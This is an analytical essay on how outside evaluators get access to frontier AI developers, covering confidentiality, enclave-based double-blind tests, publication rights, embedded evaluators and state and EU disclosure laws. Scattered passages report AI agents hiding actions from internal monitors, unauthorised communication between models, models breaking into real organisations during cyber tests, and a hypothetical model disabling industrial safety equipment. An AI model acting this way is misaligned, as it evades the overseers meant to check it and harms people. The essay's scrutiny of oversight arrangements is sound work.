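A company that shares secrets with reviewers will want to know how the reviewers protect them. In February 2026, METR published an outline of its rules. METR assigns information to six levels, from public to "internally siloed", and puts the level at the start of document and chat channel names so that staff don't have to remember it.

METR's strictest rules cover unreleased models. Each model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and staff use it even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. They also refer to the developer as the "playful-panda lab". Only the researchers evaluating the model can run it or read its answers, and they work in a separate, secret copy of METR's code.

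Much of the policy covers everyday situations in which staff might let information slip. Staff should not put sensitive names in calendar entries, because the screens outside meeting rooms display them. They should not bet on public prediction markets on subjects they may have inside knowledge of. They should also avoid confirming that METR *doesn't* have access to something, since a few such denials would let a listener work out what it does have. New employees practise handling awkward questions from a colleague.

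METR backs these rules with technical controls, such as login keys that resist phishing and a list of the only programs staff computers may run. Outside experts advise it on security, and it arranges tests and audits at least once a year. It also holds a SOC 2 Type I certificate, which covers the design of an organisation's controls at one point in time, not how well they work over the following months. The outline shows that a small non-profit can take confidentiality seriously, but not that METR would withstand a determined foreign intelligence service, which may be what worries a company with very valuable secrets.

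The rules also keep some informed opinions from the public. Outside official communications, METR asks its staff not to make sweeping remarks about AI companies, such as "no lab currently has anything close to being able to do this task". Because their organisation sees several companies' unreleased models, they are among the few people who could say this with authority. The request applies even when a remark would reveal no particular secret, because listeners would assume that it was based on one.

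### An evaluation in which neither side sees the other's secrets

All these arrangements rely on people who know a secret to keep it. In 2026, Google and several partners tried to remove that reliance for one kind of test, in which an evaluator puts private questions to a private model. The evaluator normally has two options. It can send the questions to the developer's servers, where the developer could read them, or it can ask for a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Developers almost never hand over the weights. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that Google had until then relied on contracts and on promises not to log the questions.

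The pilot ran on a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the owner of the building can't read it. The manufacturer builds a secret number into each chip, and the chip uses it to sign a hash of the software it is running. Outsiders can check what the machine will do with their data before they send any by comparing the signed hash with the one they expect.

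Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, the joint technical report by Google, the auditing institute AVERI and their partners, set out seven steps:

1. The developer prepares its model and the code that runs it, while the evaluator prepares its questions and its own code.
2. One of them starts the enclave on a cloud service. This gives that party one special power, which is to switch the enclave off.
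3. Each party asks the enclave for the signed hash of its software and checks it.
4. If the two sets of code have to fit together closely, the parties can exchange dummy versions of the model or the questions to practise on.
5. Each party uploads its real material and code, with the secret passages of the code blacked out for the other side.
6. Each party reads what it can of the other's code and approves it. The software certifies that the blacked-out passages use only operations from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
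7. The enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever party the two have chosen.

The sixth step solves the hardest problem, which is that AVERI could hardly approve code it wasn't allowed to read, since the code might copy AVERI's questions and send them to Google. But even the most secret program consists of simple operations that aren't secret, such as adding two lists of numbers. If a hidden part of the code can only do arithmetic, it can't leak anything.

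AVERI used the method to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, inexpensive Google model, with questions from the safety benchmark AILuminate. The questions covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had processed them before. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions about harmful content in Singapore. OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the PySyft software, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that Google saw neither the questions nor the answers and that the evaluators never saw the weights. An earlier trial in 2024, with Anthropic and the British institute, had used only public material, including the long-obsolete model GPT-2.

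The pilot fell short of the design. Rewriting Gemini's code to use only open operations would have taken too much work, so some of Google's proprietary code stayed in the enclave, and no outsider inspected it or checked it against the list. Google told AVERI, which accepted this. Outsiders also could not fully rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its hash, and Google's own services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. Google therefore owned the model, the cloud and part of the checking process. Isaac and colleagues write that the method can "cryptographically verify" that both sides' material stays private. That is a fair description of the design but too strong for the pilot, which protected AVERI well against an accidental leak but less well against deliberate cheating by Google.

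Trask and colleagues name legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, rather than the extra computing, which they put at under 5%, citing measurements by the chip maker Nvidia. Larger models would be harder, since this one fitted on a single chip and the largest need many.

Even a perfect enclave would not provide most of the information in an evaluation record. It can show that a particular model file answered the test questions, but not that Google's customers get the same file. It doesn't show which tests Google ran earlier, which runs it excluded or why it released the model. It also doesn't make anything public. According to MINT Research, which draws on AVERI's own report by Carly Tryens, AVERI gave its findings to Google in confidence, and nobody published a safety score for Gemini. The public learned only that the method could run. AVERI took no payment for the work.

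The same technique might let outsiders learn something about unpublished results, although the pilot did not try this. A reviewer could upload a program that searches a developer's transcripts for break-ins, and the enclave could release only the number found, so no trade secret or customer's name would leave the machine. The developer would still choose which transcripts to upload, and without an inventory of runs to compare them with, a count of zero might only mean that the transcripts containing break-ins were left out.

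## Evaluators inside the companies and control over what they publish

An outside reviewer can learn a great deal about a model and still have to keep it secret. Suppose a developer lets a reviewer read all 2,400 transcripts from the invented network test, and the reviewer finds that the middle checkpoint succeeded in 31% of its attempts without safeguards, a figure missing from the model card. If the contract lets the developer reject the reviewer's report, the public may never learn that figure. A journalist, by contrast, can publish almost anything but has little to read except the card.

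The right to see evidence is therefore separate from the right to publish conclusions, and a company can grant either one without the other.

### Contracts that required the company's approval

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with outside testers. One excerpt let testers use their work for research and academic publication, provided that the use was not commercial, it revealed no confidential information without OpenAI's written permission, and OpenAI approved the text in writing before publication.

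The excerpts define confidential information broadly, to include the tester's own work product, the outputs of any model that OpenAI has not released by the planned publication date, and the terms of the contract. A tester bound by all of these terms would need OpenAI's permission to tell readers about the restrictions on what it can publish.

Another, less restrictive excerpt exempts non-commercial research on the publicly available version of a model, and it lifts confidentiality from most other information after two years, though not from trade secrets. But the research exemption doesn't cover versions that OpenAI never released, such as early checkpoints and models without safeguards. For at least two years, testers therefore needed OpenAI's approval to publish the results that only they could obtain.

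OpenAI said it reviews testers' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Checking for errors is useful, but a company with a right of approval can call a disputed interpretation an error, and the tester then has to accept the company's view or publish nothing. OpenAI named three reports published after such a review, by METR, Apollo Research and the firm Irregular, but a list of published reports can't show whether OpenAI ever blocked or weakened one.

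These terms were still in use in June 2026, when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement. METR told readers that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve its post. Lawyers can check a post for trade secrets, but it's less obvious why a communications team should have to approve what an independent evaluator writes.

### Four companies and a silent exit

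METR had already negotiated better terms for its Frontier Risk Report, which came out in May 2026 and covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication and could comment but had no right to approve or reject it.

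METR explains that a company could withdraw at any point before it approved the first non-public fact about itself, and that METR would not tell the public. If a fifth company had joined, disliked its private report and left, METR would have published a report on four companies, and readers would have had no way to know that the company with the worst results might be missing. Nothing suggests that this happened.

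Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction in the report only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it called a subjective judgement. The report doesn't note the removal of some interesting supporting details. METR's statement that no other redactions were important to its conclusions is useful, but readers can't tell from it how much the companies removed.

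METR also held back voluntarily. It wanted to keep good working relationships with the companies, so it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between them. In some cases it dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Dropping indefensible claims is good practice, but avoiding comparisons withholds information readers might reasonably want, such as which company monitored its agents worst. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back may soften its own report even if the company has no veto.

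The same concern affected the report on the Hugging Face attack. METR and Redwood told Reuters they had changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, though they stood by their findings. They also said that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

A pilot at OpenAI that summer gave outside researchers good access but poor publication rights. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood tested the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. They could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI accompanied them on site and its devices never left the building. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page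 account of the results and the public a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose those redactions.

OpenAI had a good reason to keep some of the 61 pages secret. The researchers had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, and a public description might have helped someone use it. But that was not a reason to hide the fact that OpenAI had removed something. METR and Redwood expected more openness in future evaluations.

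### Pledges in September, negotiations in October

In September 2026, the companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside them, with access to internal systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that these evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded on 12 September by promising "employee-like access", and a few days later OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". Both companies also signed the White House accord, which called for independent evaluation but contained no details of how it should work.

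Altman's phrase covered only access. An ordinary employee can read a great deal but publish almost none of it, so an evaluator with only an employee's rights would be of little use to the public. OpenAI addressed part of this problem in a later statement. It wanted companies and assessors to agree on scope and access before testing, and assessors to disclose their methods and conflicts of interest and control their own findings. Companies could still protect sensitive information.

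Evaluators published their own minimum conditions the same month in an open letter that more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed. The letter asks for independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. The last condition matters because a company can punish a critical report without breaking any contract, by not inviting the evaluator again.

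Two people who spoke anonymously to Reuters said both companies were offering evaluators less in private negotiations than they had promised publicly. As late as 5 October, they said, the companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. One of the two people also said the companies had discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators at work. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

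Both companies disputed this account in part. Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. But it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said that it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports, that it would redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

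Much of the story is consistent with these replies. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators, and OpenAI had held such rights over METR's work in June. The anonymous sources may have exaggerated how strict the companies were, but companies used to approving reports plausibly began by asking for terms similar to those the sources described.

### Anthropic's terms for METR

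On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. The evaluators would see safety information that Anthropic was unwilling to make public, such as details of computing and training, and would publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks.

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have. Anthropic's staff may speak to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. Customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of Anthropic's models are off limits.

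The first two exclusions probably made little difference to METR, but the third might matter more because METR relies heavily on models' written reasoning. If a new architecture let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, transcripts would be weaker evidence of good behaviour, and an evaluator who knew nothing about the architecture might not realise this.

Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions, but only in what it calls narrow, predefined categories. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). This is a clear improvement on the earlier reviews of risk reports, over which Anthropic had a general veto.

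Other evaluators have weaker rights. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

- In the first tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- In the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly challenge.
- In the third, they have employee-like access and publication rights similar to those in the second.

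METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. SecureBio is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Outside scrutiny of that subject is especially valuable because Anthropic discovered that its biological filters had been off for nearly a year, but Anthropic can stop SecureBio from publishing what it finds. The company says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

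Starting new evaluators on a lower tier makes some sense, since a company can't know whether a stranger will keep its secrets. But that concern would justify only a right to redact secrets, not a requirement that Anthropic approve the rest of a new evaluator's report.

### The first test of those terms

METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research was published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. Their work was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, or roughly 27 weeks of one person's work. METR held only one interview for its 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report.

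The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent less than four working weeks at OpenAI between them. They had too much material to read in that time, which made their access to the records less useful. They handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), one of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' outputs often missed key details or were wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

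The longer stay at Anthropic gave METR enough time, but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Redaction categories that sound narrow can evidently cover a lot. If "training information" is one of them, it could include almost everything an evaluator would cite in a report on how quickly a company is improving its models. Anthropic had promised not to veto the report, however, so METR was still able to publish its conclusions and tell readers how much was missing.

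METR could also correct an impression that Anthropic's report had given. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic called the speed-up from AI significant but put it at less than a factor of two. In the version METR read, Anthropic was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

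The public sentence fairly stated Anthropic's central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to the threshold. A reader could have learned this only from someone who had seen the private version and was free to write about it.

Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. But bank examiners have a stronger position because they work for a government, so a bank can't choose them, restrict them to subjects it has approved or decline to renew their contracts.

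### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. It said the organisations would receive some of the same internal resources as its researchers, depending on what each assessment needed. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists these resources as checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documents and discussions with staff. The four agreements differ a good deal, and much of the detail about them comes from announcements that Mowshowitz quotes in his post on the program.

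Apollo Research has the most extensive published terms. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months, which could amount to about 100 weeks of one person's work if all six are full-time. Apollo will assess four claims:

- OpenAI's training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
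- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo will publish two reports with its methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions it could not answer.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It can sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run, and it sets its own priorities within those limits. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this assessment is narrower than the one METR proposed in October. That proposal was for a broad survey of misalignment, with access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. METR and OpenAI have agreed in principle on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but not yet on its scope.

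Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI models, has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in training. It cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI uses. The two organizations plan about eight more weeks of work in early 2027, when Transluce would also learn how test results influence decisions to release a model. That would address one of the largest gaps in outside access, since most evaluators see test results but not how the company used them.

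Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI safer, but it shouldn't count as an independent check in the same sense as Apollo's.

### What Apollo may repeat

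Apollo's publication terms are better than those of the summer pilot. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it may not request them merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

Information from conversations with employees falls under a stricter rule. Apollo may publish it only if OpenAI formally attests that it is true or if Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that someone switched off a monitor for a week in May. Apollo can report the gap if it finds it in the monitoring logs. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo cannot publish the engineer's claim, but it can tell readers that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits the report.

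There is a reasonable case for this rule. Employees misremember things, repeat rumours and sometimes have grudges, so printing their claims unchecked would be unfair to OpenAI and make the report unreliable. Apollo's right to disclose a refusal also discourages OpenAI from refusing, because readers would suspect that it had something to hide if it declined ten attestations.

The rule works worst when an evaluator most needs an insider's help, such as when an employee describes something that left no record or whose records OpenAI has not supplied. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection", according to Mother Jones, so it may control the independent evidence as well as the attestation. Asking for an attestation may also reveal who talked. If only three people knew about the monitor, OpenAI could easily guess which of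 them had spoken to Apollo.

A better rule might let Apollo publish a claim, marked as unconfirmed, when two employees make it separately. OpenAI could publish its denial beside the claim. Newspapers handle similar problems in roughly this way, although they usually have less access to confidential information and so less to reveal by mistake.

### Whether this is employee-like access

Critics argue that the November agreements fall well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI decides in advance which employees Apollo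 may speak to. Apollo must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches it. Mother Jones adds that, in many cases, OpenAI approves each member of the evaluators' teams.

The lack of access to Slack matters because searching it could help evaluators discover things that nobody thought to ask about. An evaluator limited to approved documents and staff could easily miss an episode like the unauthorised communication between models that an OpenAI team noticed in May, but one who could search the company's messages might find it.

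Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He considers checking this the primary job of an embedded evaluator. He and Nathan Calvin, another critic, still consider the agreements reasonable collaborations and a good first step, if better ones follow.

OpenAI defends the program. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work, says the company is giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most for the safety claims under assessment. A spokesperson told NPR that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet and that OpenAI expects to deepen these relationships over time. The company also says assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and request official statements about things they learn informally.

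This defence supports the program well but does little to support the pledge. With a limited scope, Apollo will probably learn more about its four claims in four months than it would by examining the whole company. Anthropic also keeps its newer evaluators on restricted terms. But an employee doesn't usually need permission to talk to a colleague, and neither company needed a new standard to recognise that. On the published terms, METR's access at Anthropic is much closer to "employee-like" than the access under any of OpenAI's four agreements.

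### The three dismissed employees

OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers before it announced the agreements. All three had been closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and one, Tomek Korbak, was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI said it dismissed them for some form of inappropriate information sharing during a safety collaboration with outsiders.

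The former employees say they fear OpenAI is retreating from embedded evaluation. Mikita Balesni wrote that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why these conversations were necessary when Altman had already promised continued, employee-like access, and says nobody had a good answer. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" and said the company wants to quietly abandon it.

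OpenAI may have had good grounds for the dismissals. A company that lets outsiders see its secrets needs its staff to respect the agreed limits, and good intentions don't justify every disclosure. It's also possible that OpenAI punished people for being too helpful to investigators. Outsiders can't tell which account is closer to the truth without knowing what the three employees shared and what rules applied, and Mowshowitz leaves open whether OpenAI was justified.

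Dismissed employees may be bitter, which is a reason to treat their account of their former employer's motives with caution. Their criticism of the November agreements is easier to assess because Apollo's published terms confirm that OpenAI restricts which employees Apollo can interview.

Even if the dismissals were entirely justified, they probably make other employees more careful around evaluators. An OpenAI employee who knows about a problem now has to consider that three colleagues lost their jobs over information sharing, and that Apollo must tell the company about any contact from an unapproved employee. Careful employees will often say nothing, and Apollo will have no way to measure how much information it missed.

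### Payment and other ties

Anthropic says that an evaluator should not own shares in the company it evaluates and should be financially and operationally independent of it. METR easily meets the financial requirement. It is funded by donations and raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it accepts no payment from companies for this work. It does accept free access and tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis in the autumn assessment at Anthropic.

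OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in credits for its models, and says payment never depends on the results. Some assessors decline the payment. A fee fixed in advance removes the most direct incentive to please the company, but an evaluator that depends on such fees still has a reason to please it in order to win the next contract.

The ties are harder to judge for Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. In September, Anthropic named Faculty as its first embedded evaluator, to evaluate models, run adversarial tests and check whether models behave as intended. The two companies had not yet agreed on what Faculty could see or how it would report its findings. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that independence and transparency are critical because evaluators are useful only if people trust their reports.

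Whether Faculty meets Anthropic's own standard depends partly on its parent, Accenture. If Accenture earns substantial fees from helping clients use Claude, a damaging report by Faculty could cost Accenture business even if Anthropic pays Faculty nothing. However honest Faculty's evaluators are, readers would need to know the size of those fees before relying on their report. A similar concern applies to Goodfire, which OpenAI reportedly considered buying for more than $5 billion. Goodfire is said to have declined, which suggests that it values its independence, but it has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI if OpenAI might still want to buy it.

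Money is only part of the problem, because every embedded evaluator depends on the company for access. METR could refuse all payment and still have nothing to evaluate if Anthropic and OpenAI denied it access. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR's own account of the Frontier Risk Report shows that its $71 million doesn't protect it from this pressure.

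### The terms side by side

OpenAI's November agreements all let the company redact confidential information. For the three evaluators other than Apollo, the last column of the table is based on OpenAI's general statement to Reuters in October that evaluators can disclose major redactions.

| Agreement | What evaluators can see | What the company can remove | Whether readers are told |
|---|---|---|---|
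| OpenAI's older testing contracts | Unreleased models, some without safeguards | Anything, since OpenAI must approve the text | Only if OpenAI agrees |
| METR's four-company pilot, early 2026 | Internal models, their reasoning and non-public answers | Any non-public fact about itself; it could also leave the pilot | Only if METR considers a redaction highly relevant; not if a company leaves |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Internal code, documents and some staff | Sensitive information | Not by the evaluators independently |
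| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | Material for a narrow investigation | Anything, since Anthropic must approve the text | No announced right to tell them |
| Anthropic, second tier | More internal information | Information subject to agreed redactions | Yes, and evaluators can challenge the redactions |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see, except customer data, privileged information and model architecture | Information in predefined categories | Yes, and METR can say whether it agrees |
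| OpenAI and Apollo | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Confidential information, and staff claims that nobody confirms | Yes, including refusals to attest |
| OpenAI and METR | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | Confidential information | Yes, for major redactions |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Selected models, alignment tests and some staff | Confidential information, and all results about internal-only models | Yes, for major redactions |
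| OpenAI and Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Confidential information | Yes, for major redactions |

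## What the law requires developers to disclose, and to whom

Outside evaluators see what a company has agreed to show them, and a company that dislikes the terms can refuse. A law can remove that choice. The laws on advanced AI models combine four duties:

- to publish a summary that anyone can read;
- to report to an authority in confidence;
- to keep records, which help only someone with a right to see them later;
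- to admit an auditor, who sees more than the public does.

A developer can fully meet one of these duties and still reveal almost nothing under another. An example with one omitted result shows how the duties differ. Suppose that in the invented test on simulated factory control systems, the model, with safeguards off, disabled the equipment that prevents explosions in the 6 serious attempts out of 24. The developer released the model anyway and left the test out of its system card. It sells the model in Europe and across the United States, and its revenue is above $500 million a year, the threshold for the stricter duties in the state laws.

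### Europe sends most of it to the regulator

The European Union's AI Act relies mainly on confidential reporting. Companies that make general-purpose models must document their tests and the results, and give this documentation to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, when it asks. Makers of the most capable models must also assess "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. The Act requires companies to publish a summary of their training data, but not of their safety tests.

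The code of practice goes further for companies that sign it to show that they comply. They give the AI Office a model report covering their risk assessment and its results. The report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, plus any transcripts that materially affected the company's view of the risk. If 22 of the 2,400 transcripts from the network test recorded a serious event, a random sample of five would include at least one of those 22 less than 5% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

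The public gets much less, because signatories publish a summary of the report only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. The developer should describe the factory test to the AI Office, because attacks on computer systems are among the risks the code covers. It could probably leave the test out of its public summary without breaching the code.

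Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and other information, and obtain access to a model to evaluate it. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An incomplete or misleading answer to a formal request can also lead to a fine. The Commission would have to think of asking for every cyber evaluation of the model, but if it did, the developer would take a serious risk by leaving out the factory test a second time.

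### California's summaries and redactions

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to publish reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts these public reports with the European practice of disclosing directly to regulators.

By the time it releases such a model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its safety framework. It can publish these summaries in a system card. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must have contributed in one of a few ways, such as by carrying out a cyberattack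 without meaningful human oversight.

The factory test concerns that kind of danger, but the developer could defend leaving it out in two ways. The duty covers only assessments made under the developer's own framework, so the developer could say that an engineer ran the test out of curiosity. It could also say that the law requires only a summary, and that a paragraph about a dozen cyber tests need not mention each one.

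Both arguments are weaker if the card makes a reassuring claim. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that wrote "we found no serious ability to attack industrial systems" would struggle to defend that sentence if its files recorded six disabled safety systems. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, so the developer might still avoid liability if its staff had sound reasons to think the test was broken.

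SB 53 allows a developer to redact a published document when necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the character of the redaction and justify it, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and must keep the redacted information for five years. The law does not require it to send anyone the unredacted text.

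These redaction rules don't apply to information that was never in the document. A developer that never mentions the factory test in its card has redacted nothing, so it doesn't have to explain the omission or keep the information for five years. SB 53 contains no general duty to preserve transcripts or results, so the developer could delete all 24 transcripts the day after release without violating it.

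SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. A developer must send these every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. A summary could cover an exploratory model like Anthropic's Model 2 long before the public heard of it. The summaries are exempt from public-records requests.

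Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, but the definition is narrow. Stolen model weights or a loss of control count only if somebody dies or is injured. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk. The only other category is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, which counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The break-ins by Anthropic's models during cyber tests affected real organisations but probably fit none of these categories. A result from a simulated factory certainly seems to fall outside the definition.

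California's legislators considered independent audits starting in 2030 but removed them to address opposition, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Another Californian bill from 2025, AB 1405, proposed a state register of AI auditors, and a third, SB 813, proposed independent organisations that would certify the safety of models. Neither proposal is a substitute for requiring developers to give auditors access.

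That leaves employees as the most likely source. SB 53 forbids developers to silence or punish staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The engineer who ran the factory test may well qualify. But the text of the law in AGORA protects reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, and doesn't mention outside evaluators or journalists. An employee who told METR about the test could not rely on this part of the law. This matters because OpenAI has dismissed three researchers over sharing information with outsiders.

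### New York drops its audit and Illinois adopts one

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 it does not yet bind anyone. Older descriptions of the Act are out of date. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an annual independent audit and a right for state officials to see unredacted safety protocols. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the governor signed a replacement text on 27 March 2026. The replacement does not require the annual audit.

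The final version of New York's RAISE Act is much closer to California's law. Developers publish transparency reports and send incident reports to the Department of Financial Services, according to Davis Polk. PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* lists a similar ban on misleading claims, with the same good-faith exception. Developers have only 72 hours to report an incident, though, and the department can share the reports with other authorities. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the department will also publish an annual report from 2028. The amendment cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of the original amounts, or $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

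Illinois's SB 315 copies much of the text of California's law and adds the audit requirement that the other two states had dropped. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls Illinois the first state to require independent audits of these developers. Most of the law applies from January 2027, and the audit requirement applies from January 2028. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that this schedule leaves time to build an auditing profession that barely exists.

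The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the official text of SB 315, sets out how the audit works:

1. Each year, a large developer hires an auditor with relevant expertise. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.
2. The auditor gets all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the law. The developer may forbid copying and note-taking, or insist that the auditor read everything on its premises.
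3. The auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied, describes material deviations, assesses internal controls, and states what information the audit covered.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. It sends the same redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency agency.

The auditor has a good argument that the factory transcripts are "reasonably necessary". The audit covers the section of the law that bans misleading statements, and nobody can judge whether a summary misleads without knowing what it left out. The developer might argue that the auditor only has to check whether the required summaries were published. The law also doesn't require the developer to keep an inventory of its tests, so an auditor who has never heard of the factory test might not ask for its transcripts.

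Even if the auditor did find the failure, the developer could black out trade secrets or security details in the report before the state read it, because the law gives state officials who ask for access only a redacted version. The developer would have to justify the redactions, and the Attorney General could investigate further. The law also exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, which suggests that its drafters expected officials to obtain one some other way.

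If the developer released the model in March 2027, no audit would be due until 2028, and customers could have used the model for more than a year before the public learned anything from an audit.

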